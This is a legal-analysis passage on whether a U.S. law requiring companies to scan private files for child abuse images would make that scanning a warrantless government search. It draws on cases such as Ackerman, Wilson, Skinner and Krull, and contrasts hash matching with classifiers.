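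Federal law keeps this scanning voluntary, since companies must report abuse images but need not look for them. Defendants have often argued that companies scan as agents of the government, and courts have generally rejected the argument, partly because nobody makes the companies do it. A federal duty to scan private files would remove that answer:

1. The company searches a user's private files because a statute orders it to.
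2. The defendant persuades a judge that the company acted for the government, so the Fourth Amendment applies.
3. The government had no warrant and no reason to suspect this user.
4. The judge excludes the flagged picture, and possibly whatever the police found because of it, such as files on a laptop they seized after the report.

A law meant to catch more offenders could therefore help some of them avoid conviction, even if the software found the same picture it would have found without the law.

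Courts already closely enforce the boundary between private and official searches. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four pictures attached to an email, and an analyst at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children opened the email and all four pictures. An appeals court treated the Center as part of the government or its agent and held that the analyst had searched further than AOL, though a later ruling let prosecutors use the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit threw out a conviction because an officer without a warrant had opened pictures that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed in that case. Two other appeals courts have accepted a hash match as enough for police to open a file without a warrant.

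Supporters of a mandate can cite *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The Supreme Court treated drug tests that railway companies ran under federal rules as government searches, but allowed them without warrants because they served railway safety rather than prosecution. That reasoning does not fit scanning for child sexual abuse material well, because companies must report what they find and the reports go to police. In 2001 the court ruled against a public hospital in Charleston that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to police. A duty to delete matches without reporting anyone would be closer to the railway case, but it would give up the chance to find abusers.

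*Skinner* also makes it risky to replace a command with strong encouragement. Some of the railway tests were optional, but the court still attributed them to the government because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results. Scanning under an American version of Britain's codes might therefore still count as government action.

There is a better defence for tools that detect only known images. The Supreme Court has held that using a drug-detection dog at a lawful traffic stop does not infringe a legitimate privacy interest, because the dog reveals only contraband. Hash matching against a reliable list works in much the same way. The defence wouldn't extend to software that looks for new images or grooming, because a classifier can also flag innocent material, such as family photographs at the beach.

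Prosecutors could also rely on *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed evidence that police had gathered while reasonably relying on a statute later found unconstitutional. Early convictions based on evidence from a scanning law might therefore survive, but this argument would weaken once a court had struck the law down.

The Fourth Amendment does not prevent the government from requiring searches of public posts and adverts, because people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they publish to everyone. An American mandate limited to public content would still have to comply with the First Amendment and, if a state imposed it, Section 230.
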